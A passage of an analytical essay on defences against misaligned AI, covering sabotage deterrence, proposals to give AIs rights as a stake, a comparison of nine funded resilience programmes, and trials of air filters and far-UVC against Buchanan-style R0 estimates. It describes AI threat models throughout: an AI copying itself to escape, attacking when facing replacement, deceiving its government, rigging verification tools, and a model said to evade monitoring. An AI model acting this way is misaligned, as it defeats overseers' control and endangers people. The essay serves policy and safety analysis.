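The threat works on state leaders, who have a country to protect and can weigh the harm a project might bring to it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the arrangement needs rational actors. The threat is less likely to deter the AI itself. Rivals would ideally strike during training, when there may be no finished system that could respond to a threat. An AI that has already copied itself elsewhere loses little when a missile hits its old data centre, and one that expects to be replaced loses nothing it expected to keep.

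Rivals would attack a trusted AI's data centres because its project looked threatening. Since the AI depends on those data centres, the threat of attack gives it a reason to make the project look harmless, or to persuade its own government that the rivals are bluffing. It gives the AI much less reason to abandon its aims.

Mutual sabotage could still protect people from misaligned AI by reducing the number of dangerous systems or delaying their arrival. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence and prevent many losses of control. Barnett and Scher judge the risk of losing control to be medium under mutual sabotage, compared with high under today's light regulation, but they also judge that mutual sabotage carries a high risk of war. Barnett and Scher rightly treat the arrangement as a restriction on development, because it slows down the builders but gives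 no protection once a misaligned system exists.

The threat of sabotage also conflicts with hardening, because it is credible only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. According to Barnett and Scher, security would have to be good enough to keep AI models from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt each other's work. If a defensive programme made software nearly impossible to break into, states would lose the quieter forms of sabotage and be left with bombing.

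### Giving an AI something to lose

If an AI would attack because it has nothing to lose, people could try giving it something to lose. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, have developed this idea furthest. They model humans and AIs as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, each does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

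Defensive technology on its own doesn't end the dilemma. Suppose better defences halve the AI's gain from a one-sided attack, from 5,000 to 2,500. The AI would then prefer peace if humans left it alone. But humans in this model still gain by shutting it down, and an AI that expects this gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. The defences may still save many lives in the fight that follows.

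The obvious thing to give the AI is a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein show that this can work, but only narrowly. Humans could still make the AI spend nearly all its time on their goals, and in their example the AI gets 1,500 by obeying while humans get 3,500. Both sides prefer that to the alternatives. Now suppose that a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 from the start, instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting and keep more than 3,000 to prefer the bargain themselves, and 3,999 is too little for both. The promise is also hard to believe, because every protection for the AI leaves humans with less, which gives the AI reason to expect them to withdraw it later.

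Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI might supply a cancer cure in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and over time the prospect of further trade becomes worth more than anything either side could seize today. A contract could not rule out war itself, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. In the deterrence condition, V and C both rise, because trade makes the AI's present position more valuable and an attack would forfeit it.

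Salib and Goldstein say their proposal is meant for systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, since an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from it. Even with a moderately capable AI, the proposal works only if people can supply something the AI wants. An AI short of chips might pay people well to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private, because each of these could upset the balance.

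Their results depend on the assumed payoffs, and they acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible. They also assume that attack has the advantage over defence, which defensive technology is supposed to change.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) rejects the objection that rights for AI would outlaw the off-switch. It argues that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and that the law would still allow an off-switch as long as its use followed due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so safety and rights may conflict less for AI than for humans.

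Whether the stake deters an attack depends on the details of that process. If a company can delete an AI whenever it likes, the AI's rights are worth little and it again has nothing to lose by attacking. If nobody can ever take the rights away, an attack doesn't put them at risk. *Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to this second problem by proposing that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs, as inalienable property. With V = 80 and C = 0 in the condition, the AI attacks at any chance of success, because it keeps its 80 even if it fails. The proposal does not rely on forfeiture alone, since it also expects many different AI systems to check one another. The stake deters an attack only if the AI keeps it by behaving well and loses it by attacking, and humans can tell which it has done.

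Thane Ruthenis doubted that they could. In the online discussion of Buterin's essay, Ruthenis argued that ordinary humans cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can neither enforce it nor check it, and the AI could rig any checking tools it supplied. Ruthenis was discussing a bargain between humans and one AI against others, but the objection also applies to a promise of rights. It is strongest for superintelligent systems, which Salib and Goldstein already leave out. A credible stake could still give a less capable AI that expects to be replaced a reason to hold back, which further punishment cannot do.

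### Armour for the sheep, or a hunt for the wolves

Buterin concluded in *My response to AI 2027* that defensive technology should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He would rather make people and systems harder to hurt than try to find and stop every attacker, which he thinks requires one dominant power that watches everybody. States alarm each other by trying to build such a power where none exists. If there is one, a powerful AI could take over its surveillance and use it to attack.

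Kokotajlo thought this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He also preferred armour where there was a choice, but thought there often wasn't one. Society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He wanted to decide case by case, and thought armour was not enough against superintelligence. He wrote that it might be acceptable for weaker AI systems to be misaligned, but that the most powerful ones at any time have to be aligned.

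The comparison with murder combines two effects of policing. The prospect of prison deters some people from killing, and imprisonment keeps convicted murderers away from further victims. Threats may not deter an AI that expects to be replaced, but finding a hostile AI and shutting it down is useful even if it can't be deterred. Shutting it down works only if people can reach every copy, which is much harder once the AI has left its developer's computers.

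Armour only helps if someone pays for it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had not yet read Buterin's essay when he joined the discussion, but he challenged the general hope that defensive AI would keep ahead of destructive AI. He asked where people could find an AI that talks users out of psychosis brought on by other AI systems, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. One missing product doesn't prove that society will always be late, but it shows why a defence that would work against any attacker should get no credit until someone has installed it.

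## Reading what funded programmes say they defend against

By late October 2026, AI companies and governments had promised well over a billion dollars to programmes that build or buy defensive technology, most of it as credit for the companies' own products. The funders describe their work with the same few words, such as resilience and defence, so a reader can't tell from them whether anyone had a misaligned AI in mind. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told the magazine Big Think that the "defensive" label made little sense to him: "Defensive of who, from what?" The magazine added that almost anyone can claim to be defending something, including people who sell surveillance or censorship.

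For a particular programme, Weyl's question usually has an answer. A reader can find most of it by putting five questions to the programme's documents:

1. Which attacker does the funder name?
2. Which class of defence does the money buy: deterrence-based, access-based or actor-agnostic?
3. Would the defence still work if no human were behind the attack?
4. Has anyone tested it against autonomous agents?
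5. How much money has the funder committed, and in what form?

A call for proposals shows what the funder hoped to fund, a grant list shows what it funded, and published results show what the work produced. Calls are easy to word broadly, so the grant list is better evidence where the two disagree. Few funders discuss whether a defence would work against a misaligned AI acting without a human, so readers usually have to judge this themselves. They can imagine the same attack with the human removed and check which parts of the defence would stop working, as the threat of prison would but a server's security patches would not.

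### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, runs a programme called AI Resilience, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares the programme's task to the hydrants, fire brigades and building codes that made fire safe to live with. He divides the work into four streams: biological threats, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effect on young people.

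The attacker differs between streams. In the biological stream it is always a person, a "malicious actor" who uses AI to help make a pathogen. In the cybersecurity stream, Zaremba worries about AI's coding ability "in the wrong hands", though he also wants to prepare for new security problems that artificial general intelligence would bring. The AI itself is the danger only in the model-safety stream, where he writes of models that "break out", deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. The stream on young people has no attacker.

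The classes of defence are just as mixed. Making it harder to obtain expertise, equipment and materials is access-based. Protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures are actor-agnostic. Zaremba gives priority to "pathogen-agnostic" measures, which is a different category. A smallpox vaccine is actor-agnostic because it works no matter who released the smallpox, but it isn't pathogen-agnostic because it does nothing against influenza. An air filter is both. In cybersecurity, the Foundation expects to help organisations that cannot afford their own AI-assisted defences, and most of that help should also be actor-agnostic. The model-safety stream is meant for independent evaluators, public infrastructure for verifying that models are safe in use, and alignment research. That work fits none of the classes, because it acts on the AI before any attack begins.

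If an AI attacks from outside without a human directing it, the filters and patches still work. Restrictions on expertise do not, because the AI already has it, and controls on materials work only until the AI finds a person willing to buy them. None of these measures protects against an AI that already runs the organisation's computers. The programme relies on the model-safety stream for that, so the answer to the third question depends on how the Foundation divides its money. Zaremba reports no tests against autonomous agents, but the programme had not yet announced its first grants.

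The OpenAI Foundation is known for a $25 billion commitment, but that covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience, and it has no end date. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, who chairs the board, promised at least $1 billion over the following year, spread across life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. The firmest figure for resilience alone is the "more than $130 million" in grants that Zaremba said the Foundation was working to finalise, about half of one per cent of the $25 billion. He names no recipients and doesn't say how the money is divided between the streams. Taylor had not listed cybersecurity among the first priorities, so the plan was still changing. In October 2026 the Foundation was still promising on its home page to share more information soon.

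The programme therefore names misaligned AI as a threat in one stream, but the physical and digital barriers that would work against it are planned in two others. People outside the programme can't yet tell how much funding each stream will get.

### Taking a mission statement for a funded threat model

Zaremba says the model-safety stream aims to "solidify humanity's control of the models we create". That statement does not show that the Foundation has spent the $130 million on keeping AI under control, because funders write mission statements to cover everything they might one day do.

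Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), shows how much a programme's funding can differ from its mission. ARIA first wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce "the risks of other AI agents". In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, revised in May 2026, ARIA says it had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. It has since changed course, partly because AI was progressing so quickly. ARIA describes the core mission, a mathematical toolkit for giving assurances about AI, as unchanged. But the open call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* seeks teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security-critical software and proving mathematically that it has the properties it needs, with each team stating its own threat model.

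ARIA's 2024 thesis describes building a guard for AI agents, but the current call does not fund that. The new work may still protect people from misaligned AI through machine-checked proofs. In such a proof, a computer verifies every step of an argument that a program has some property, for example that no message from outside can make it reveal a password. The proof holds regardless of who wrote the program or who attacks it. A misaligned AI that wrote the code could not hide a flaw that breaks the proven property, provided that people chose the right property and the checker is sound. Few of the other programmes offer any protection against an AI that its owners already trust.

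Entrepreneurs First, a London firm that recruits people to found companies, had an even broader mission. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a programme for technology against "the biggest threats we face", from pandemics and cybercrime to powerful AI and nuclear war. Matt Clifford, the firm's co-founder, had advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute. Founders received a stipend for 12 weeks, after which the firm could invest $125,000 for 8 per cent of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Clifford asked founders, among other things, what governments would need against terrorists with better hacking tools, and what technologies would make a world with billions of AI agents "go well". The second question could lead to a tool that catches misaligned agents, but it could equally lead to payment software for well-behaved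 ones. Which threats Entrepreneurs First actually funded work against therefore depended on the companies the founders chose to build.

Grants can also turn out broader than their announcement. The AI Security Institute, Clifford's old advisory project, funds research on protecting society from AI. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* presented the scheme as a defence against deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks, all of which can happen without a misaligned AI. More than 150 reviewers cut the applications to 82, and the institute chose 20 of these. The 20 include work on how AI systems make decisions, which aims to make their choices "more aligned". The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* puts the grants at up to £200,000 each, so this first round can cost at most £4 million. The whole scheme has a budget of £8.5 million, according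 to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024).

### Taking silence about AI attackers for lack of cover

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a group of large technology firms early access to a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes threats from state-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and from criminals who cause perhaps $500 billion in losses a year. Anthropic also warns that such abilities may spread to people who won't use them safely, but it does not mention an AI that attacks for reasons of its own.

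Anthropic's description of Glasswing doesn't use the term "misaligned AI", but the project is more relevant to that threat than the description suggests. One of the flaws the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine. The maintainers have fixed it, and the fix works as well against an escaped AI as against a human attacker. The model also found nearly all of the flaws without human steering, so they are the kind of flaw that an autonomous attacker of similar ability would find.

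Using an agent to find flaws is still a weaker test than having agents attack the repaired system, since those agents may find something the first search missed. Glasswing also gives an AI model access to some of the world's most important code. If that model were misaligned, the programme would have given it the kind of access that patches protect against least.

OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak. In September 2026 its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offered $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to organisations that run essential services. Water companies, electricity networks, local governments and community banks can use the models to review old code, find weaknesses and test repairs. The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) quotes OpenAI as wanting to make these organisations' systems "harder to attack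 and easier to repair". OpenAI warned of "AI-enabled" attacks but did not say who would direct them. The repairs would protect against attacks by either a person or an AI.

Biological programmes need to be read the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that lets vetted developers and American government bodies use a specialised biology model to prepare for "biological threats". It says little about who might cause those threats, but a vaccine or a detector would work much the same whoever did.

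Sometimes, though, a programme that mentions only human attackers does protect only against them. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, its two objectives are to speed up research into diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to ensure that AI "doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon". The second objective addresses people who ask AI for help. Training a model to refuse them gives no protection if the model itself tries to build the weapon. Some safeguards would do better, such as training the model without the dangerous knowledge, but the objective as worded doesn't require them. So the vaccine research helps protect against misaligned AI but the safeguards mostly don't, although the British government calls both biosecurity.

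### Nine programmes compared

The table applies the five questions to these programmes and to a second grant scheme, the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*, the fund's four priorities are alignment, resilience, safeguards against misuse and "control protocols", which are ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned. "None found" in the table doesn't rule out a test, because funders may run tests without publishing them.

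| Programme | Attacker named | Defence funded | Works with no human behind the attack? | Tested against autonomous agents? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurs First def/acc (2024) | Terrorists, cybercriminals, "powerful AI" in general | Whatever founders build | Yes for cyber and pandemic defences, otherwise depends on the company | None found | $250,000 per company |
| AI Security Institute systemic grants | Makers of deepfakes, hackers; one theme on aligned AI decisions | Research of several kinds | In part | None found | £8.5m |
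| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | People misusing AI, and misaligned AI | Safeguards, control, alignment, resilience | Yes, apart from safeguards against misuse | None found | – |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | Left to each team | Proven software (actor-agnostic) | Yes, within the proof's assumptions | None found | £59m |
| OpenAI Foundation AI Resilience | Malicious people; models that "break out" | Access-based and actor-agnostic, plus alignment research | In part | None found | Over $130m, not yet final |
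| OpenAI Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | "AI-enabled" attackers | Finding and fixing flaws (actor-agnostic) | Yes, against outsiders | None found | $1bn, mostly credit |
| Anthropic Project Glasswing | State hackers, criminals | Finding and fixing flaws (actor-agnostic) | Yes, against outsiders | An agent found the flaws; no attack on repaired systems found | $100m credit, $4m cash |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Anyone who asks AI for a weapon | Model safeguards (access-based), vaccine research | Vaccines yes, safeguards mostly no | None found | £100m, plus up to £200m in credit and access |
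| OpenAI Rosalind Biodefense | Biological threats in general | Tools for developers of biodefences | Yes, for vaccines and detectors | None found | – |

Three of the nine programmes, the OpenAI Foundation's and the AI Security Institute's two, name misaligned AI. Five cover it at least partly without naming it, and one, the UK lab, mostly leaves it out. The systemic grants count as naming it only because of one theme among their 20 projects, so a stricter reader would count two programmes instead of three. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British state are behind eight of the nine, so these shares may not hold for defensive funding in general.

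"Covers" here means that at least some of the funded work would help against an AI attacking from outside. Only the Challenge Fund's control protocols, the Foundation's model-safety stream, ARIA's proofs and perhaps the research on AI decisions would help against an AI that people already trust. Three programmes mention misaligned AI, and in each, the part that mentions it funds research on AI systems themselves. None of the nine programmes is aimed at finding out what a hospital or a water company would need to withstand an escaped or hostile AI.

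The share of funding that goes to programmes naming misaligned AI depends on whether credit and model access are counted. At $1.30 to the pound, the six programmes with a published total come to about $1.7 billion, and the two that name misaligned AI account for about 8 per cent of it. Without credit and model access, the total falls to about $350 million, and the same two account for about 40 per cent. Both shares are overstated, because they include the Foundation's work on pandemics and young people.

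The difference comes mainly from Daybreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026) describes a pledge to spend $1 billion on subsidies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) specifies that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use up within six months. A water company cannot use that credit to hire an engineer. If OpenAI's prices include a profit margin, the offer also costs the company less than a billion dollars. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) makes the same distinction for the UK lab, where the companies are contributing credits and model access instead of cash. Credit can be very useful to a defender who needs exactly that product, but anyone who adds it to a cash grant should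 say so.

The table leaves out funds that support work only on the AI, not on society's defences. One is The Alignment Project, an international research fund that the AI Security Institute created. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI gave it $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing its total to more than £27 million. Another is the AI Safety Fund, which the leading developers and several philanthropists support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at over $10 million. Both are small compared with Daybreak, but companies also spend money on alignment internally, which these figures don't include.

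### Whether the money comes before the harm

Yudkowsky gives the example that nobody built an AI to protect people from chatbot-induced psychosis before the harm occurred. We can use the dates of the programmes in the table to check roughly how often harm occurs before anyone builds a defence.

Daybreak fits his pattern fairly well. OpenAI launched it in May 2026 for approved defenders. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in credit. In July, during a test, one of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, warned in an open letter of a "narrowing window" to prepare for AI attacks. The $1 billion offer came a week later, though nobody has shown that the Hugging Face breach caused it.

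OpenAI also announced the programme on the same day as Astra, a new model. The company called Astra its most capable model yet and said it could at times try to evade human monitoring. Utilities had six months of credit and still had old systems to repair, while OpenAI was already bringing Astra to customers.

The Foundation's work on young people also addresses a familiar problem. Zaremba wants research into how AI affects children's learning and relationships, and notes that many children already use it every day. Deepfakes and misinformation were also familiar problems when the AI Security Institute opened its first call in October 2024.

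Glasswing is the best counterexample. Anthropic held back its new model from general release and gave it to defenders first, though their head start was only a matter of months. The launch partners and more than 40 other organisations could use the model, and the group later grew to over 200, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD flaw and two others before Anthropic publicly described them. Many other flaws were still open, so Anthropic published only coded fingerprints of them, which would let it later prove what it had found without helping an attacker. By October 2026 it was moving Glasswing's members into a wider scheme that gives security professionals its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

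ARIA also started early, in 2024, and the two biological programmes began before any AI-made pandemic. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore too strong as a claim about when funding starts, but it holds up better as a claim about when defences are ready. After more than two years, ARIA is still inviting teams to build software components, and for a different purpose from its original one. The Foundation was still finalising its grants, and the UK lab had barely been announced. Of the nine programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak offer the clearest examples of repaired systems, and both fix software that needed fixing anyway.

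That may be the reason they moved first. A water company has a use for secure software today because criminals already attack it. A firm that sold only protection against an escaped AI would struggle to find customers before one had escaped. Buterin makes a similar point about d/acc in general, arguing that technology without a central owner fits badly with most business models and needs public funding. If so, the defences most likely to be in place before a misaligned AI attacks are those that funders justify by pointing to human attackers. Protection that only a misaligned AI would make necessary, such as a reliable way to notice that a trusted system has turned against its owners, depends on people paying for it before any harm occurs.

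## Testing biological defences

Ordinary illness gives people a reason to clean indoor air long before anyone releases a biological weapon. It also allows researchers to test the equipment by installing filters and ultraviolet lamps in care homes and schools and counting infections. Most of the effects they have found are much smaller than Buterin's argument against *AI 2027* requires.

A person with an airborne infection breathes out particles, some of which float around a room for hours. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter traps them, and ventilation replaces the room's air. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of the microbes inside them, so that the microbes can no longer infect anyone. Older ultraviolet lamps shine above people's heads and rely on air currents to carry microbes up into the beam. Newer lamps, called far-UVC, use a shorter wavelength that can shine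 on people within set exposure limits.

Masks and other protective equipment shield the wearer. Sequencing the genetic material in a sample, such as an air sample, can detect a previously unknown virus, whereas a PCR test detects only the viruses it was designed to find. Countermeasures include vaccines, drugs and treatments that strengthen the immune system.

Filters, lamps, masks and vaccines work whether a human or an AI released the pathogen. Sequencing depends on the response it triggers, which is usually isolation. Isolation also works whoever released the pathogen, but it requires infected people to cooperate.

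### Buterin's estimate

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Defences lower that number. An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer than one.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimated that defensive measures together could cut the spread of airborne diseases "by perhaps 10-20x". As an illustration, he suggested a fourfold cut from better air, a threefold cut from infected people learning at once that they need to quarantine, and a cut of 1.5 times from a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways. Multiplied together, these come to 18. He concluded that no existing airborne disease could then spread, not even measles, whose R0 researchers usually put at 12 to 18. Dividing those two figures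 by the size of the cut gives the number of people each measles case would still infect:

| Total cut in transmission | Measles with R0 of 12 | Measles with R0 of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18 times | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Buterin's conclusion holds at the top of his range. An 18-fold cut puts the most contagious measles exactly at the threshold for spread, and at the bottom of the range measles spreads in both cases.

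Estimates of R0 for measles are uncertain too. *Guarding the gatekeepers*, a review of measles control in hospitals, gives 12 to 18 as typical but found published values from 1.4 to 770. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (2026) fitted a model to 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries, and fewer than 13 per cent of them gave a median between 12 and 18. R0 depends on how people live as well as on the virus, so measures that stop measles in one town could fail in a more crowded one.

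Defences that miss the threshold can still be useful. If every measles case infects 12 people, the sixth round of infection from a single case contains about three million people, compared with about three if every case infects 1.2. At the lower rate, the outbreak still grows, but slowly enough for doctors to trace most of the cases.

The bigger difficulty is that multiplying the three cuts assumes each applies in full to the transmission the others leave. If only 70 per cent of infected people isolate after a positive test, and isolation cuts their transmission by two-thirds, the remaining transmission is 0.3 + 0.7 × ⅓, or 53 per cent. That is a 1.9-fold cut instead of a threefold one. Buterin's combined cut would fall from 18-fold to about 11-fold, and measles would spread again even with an R0 of 12.

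Cleaner air can also reduce transmission only so far, because it can't stop infections that people pass on by touch or by coughing on someone nearby. If those account for 30 per cent of transmission, even perfectly clean air cuts the total by a factor of only 3.3. Buterin's fourfold cut requires at least three-quarters of transmission to go through air that the equipment can reach. Nobody knows whether that much does, and Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) reported in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* that they knew of no data on how transmission divides between the routes.

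### What the trials found

Hay and colleagues recruited 91 English care homes and put HEPA filters in the communal rooms and some bedrooms of about half the homes. Residents with bedroom filters had 0.99 respiratory infections each over the winter, compared with 1.04 for similar residents in the other homes. The adjusted ratio was 0.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall to a rise of about a third. A fourfold cut in transmission should have produced a much larger fall than the one observed. Yet a manufacturer had shown that its filter could remove more than 99 per cent of virus particles from a test chamber in 20 minutes.

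Staff reported that the typical bedroom filter was on for 97 per cent of days, so the result probably isn't due to filters being left off. But the bedroom units ran on their quietest setting, which may have cleaned too little air. Residents may also have caught most of their infections at close range. Hay and colleagues doubted that care homes would accept more filters or stronger ones, because of the cost, noise and draught.

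Figures from American schools show how much air a fourfold cut would involve. Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, studied 200 classrooms, some with four HEPA purifiers and others with four identical machines that had no filter. A typical classroom held 247 cubic metres of air and already changed it 3.3 times an hour. Together the four purifiers cleaned 720 cubic metres an hour, equivalent to another 2.9 changes. In a well-mixed room, doubling the rate at which air is replaced or cleaned halves the amount of virus in it, so the purifiers should have roughly halved the concentration. Cutting it to a quarter would take 13.2 changes an hour, or about 14 purifiers in every classroom. (This ignores virus that settles or decays by itself.)

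Sun and colleagues found that the odds of high exposure to viruses fell by half, but they could not confirm the reduction because the confidence interval ran from a 92 per cent fall to a threefold rise. They did find about one fewer kind of virus per classroom. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* (2026) mentions a more encouraging trial in 95 Italian classrooms, where absence was 11 per cent lower in those with purifiers, though children also miss school for reasons other than infection.

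Ultraviolet light can treat air much faster than a portable filter. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, cite an experiment in which far-UVC removed live airborne bacteria as effectively as 35 to 184 air changes an hour. They also tried far-UVC lamps in two Danish care homes and compared these with ten homes that had none. The home with lamps in its common rooms had 88 per cent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. If that result held up, it would be better than Buterin assumed.

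Further studies probably won't find a reduction that large. The second home had lamps in the bedrooms as well, so they should have worked at least as well there, but its infections fell by only 31 per cent, with a confidence interval that includes no effect. Kristensen and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They did not assign the homes at random, and they suspected that chance or some unmeasured difference between the homes had affected the result. They also counted urinary infections, which cleaner air has no obvious way of preventing, and the lamps' manufacturer is listed among their affiliations.

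*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet appliances in the shared spaces of four Australian care homes. Over two years, the researchers alternated six-week periods with the appliances on and off, and recorded 227 infections in the "on" periods and 248 in the "off" periods. The difference, a ratio of 0.91, was not statistically significant. In a further analysis, added because the trial had run longer than planned, they found 12.2 per cent fewer infections a week with the appliances on.

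*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (2025) reports that early studies suggested ultraviolet lamps were very effective against measles, but later studies failed to repeat the success. Researchers have since blamed the failures on occupants who went on infecting one another despite the lamps. Two trials may provide better evidence. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial in 12 French nursing homes that uses dummy devices so that nobody knows which are working. Its second winter is planned to end in April 2026. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a randomised trial of far-UVC in long-term care.

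If we treat the effect of cleaner air that Shoubridge and colleagues measured as a 1.1-fold cut in transmission, and leave Buterin's other two cuts unchanged, the three cuts together reduce transmission about 5-fold. Each measles case would still infect 2.4 to 3.6 people on average, but each case of a virus with an R0 of 3 would infect only 0.6, so that virus would die out. The defences could therefore fail against measles and still stop many less contagious diseases.

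The trials may also understate what clean air could do. Each one treated a few rooms, and people could still catch infections elsewhere. If a whole city installed the equipment, preventing one person's infection would also protect the people they would have infected. None of the trials tested citywide use, so citing them as proof that air measures fail overstates the evidence, as manufacturers do when they cite only test-chamber results.

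Buterin's other two cuts have less support. The threefold cut needs a test that alerts people to an infection within hours, without their having to do anything, and he lists such tests as still under development. He doesn't include masks in his estimate. Shoubridge and colleagues note that masks and distancing reduce but do not eliminate the risk from airborne viruses, and people need a warning before they will wear masks. As for fast countermeasures, scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved its first vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily quick by earlier standards, but the virus had already spread around the world.

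### An attacker that plans around the defences

None of these trials tested a virus designed to get past a filter. An attacker who knows that offices and schools have clean air will prefer a disease that spreads some other way, or will target people who live and work in places without the equipment. Buterin acknowledges that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), which immune systems might fail to stop. He thinks mirror life could not produce the sudden, complete victory that *AI 2027* describes.

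Biological defenders have an advantage that software defenders lack, because their attackers can't quickly test what works. An AI can find out within minutes which of its phishing emails get through, but an attacker who releases a disease has to wait weeks to see how it spreads, and may alert everyone in the meantime.

An attacker who releases several diseases at once gains little against filters and lamps, which work regardless of the pathogen, but much more against most vaccines and drugs. If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of containing each of twelve diseases, and the chances are independent, they have only a 28 per cent chance of containing all twelve. They would also have to divide the same laboratories and factories among all twelve.

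The attack in *AI 2027* also delays the harm, so that almost everyone is infected before anyone falls ill. That would defeat a system that relies on doctors noticing sick patients. Buterin answers that widespread sequencing would detect the attack anyway, even if it used biological agents that become dangerous only in combination. This is one of his better arguments, because a pathogen has to copy itself to spread, and the copies leave genetic traces whether or not anyone has symptoms.

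Someone still has to recognise the trace and act on it. Sun and colleagues found viruses in 98.5 per cent of their classroom air samples, and as many as 13 kinds in one room, with no attack under way. They looked for only 19 viruses, chosen in advance, and collected each sample over a week. The people running a monitoring network would have to read all the genetic material in their samples, pick out the one sequence that mattered, and convince a government to close schools because of a virus that had not yet made anyone ill. If each case infects three people every five days, a month's delay multiplies the number of new cases by 729.

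### Stopping the order instead of the disease

DNA companies can prevent an attack at an earlier stage by screening orders for known pathogens, but this restricts access only for attackers who have to order DNA. Screening could hinder an AI outside its developer's control, which would need a person to place the order. It could also stop an AI that strikes early, since an attacker in a hurry is likely to choose a known pathogen. It is much weaker against a design that matches nothing on the list, and it doesn't stop an AI that already runs a laboratory with its own supplies. Filters can still protect people once a disease is spreading, when screening no longer helps.

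Hendrycks and colleagues mention DNA screening as a precedent that AI companies could follow, but that is not evidence of how often screening stops an attack. The reasons for screening hold even if AI never turns against people. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. As expertise becomes easier to get, preventing attacks depends more on checking who obtains the materials.

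### Whether biology favours the attacker

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that cures for engineered pathogens would lag behind the creation of new threats. Developing a cure is complex and slow, the pathogen multiplies while people wait, and many natural viruses still have no cure. They expect that AI-assisted design could produce something worse than the Black Death, which killed roughly half of Europe's population without any engineering. This is one of their reasons for restricting access to AI systems that can engineer such weapons.

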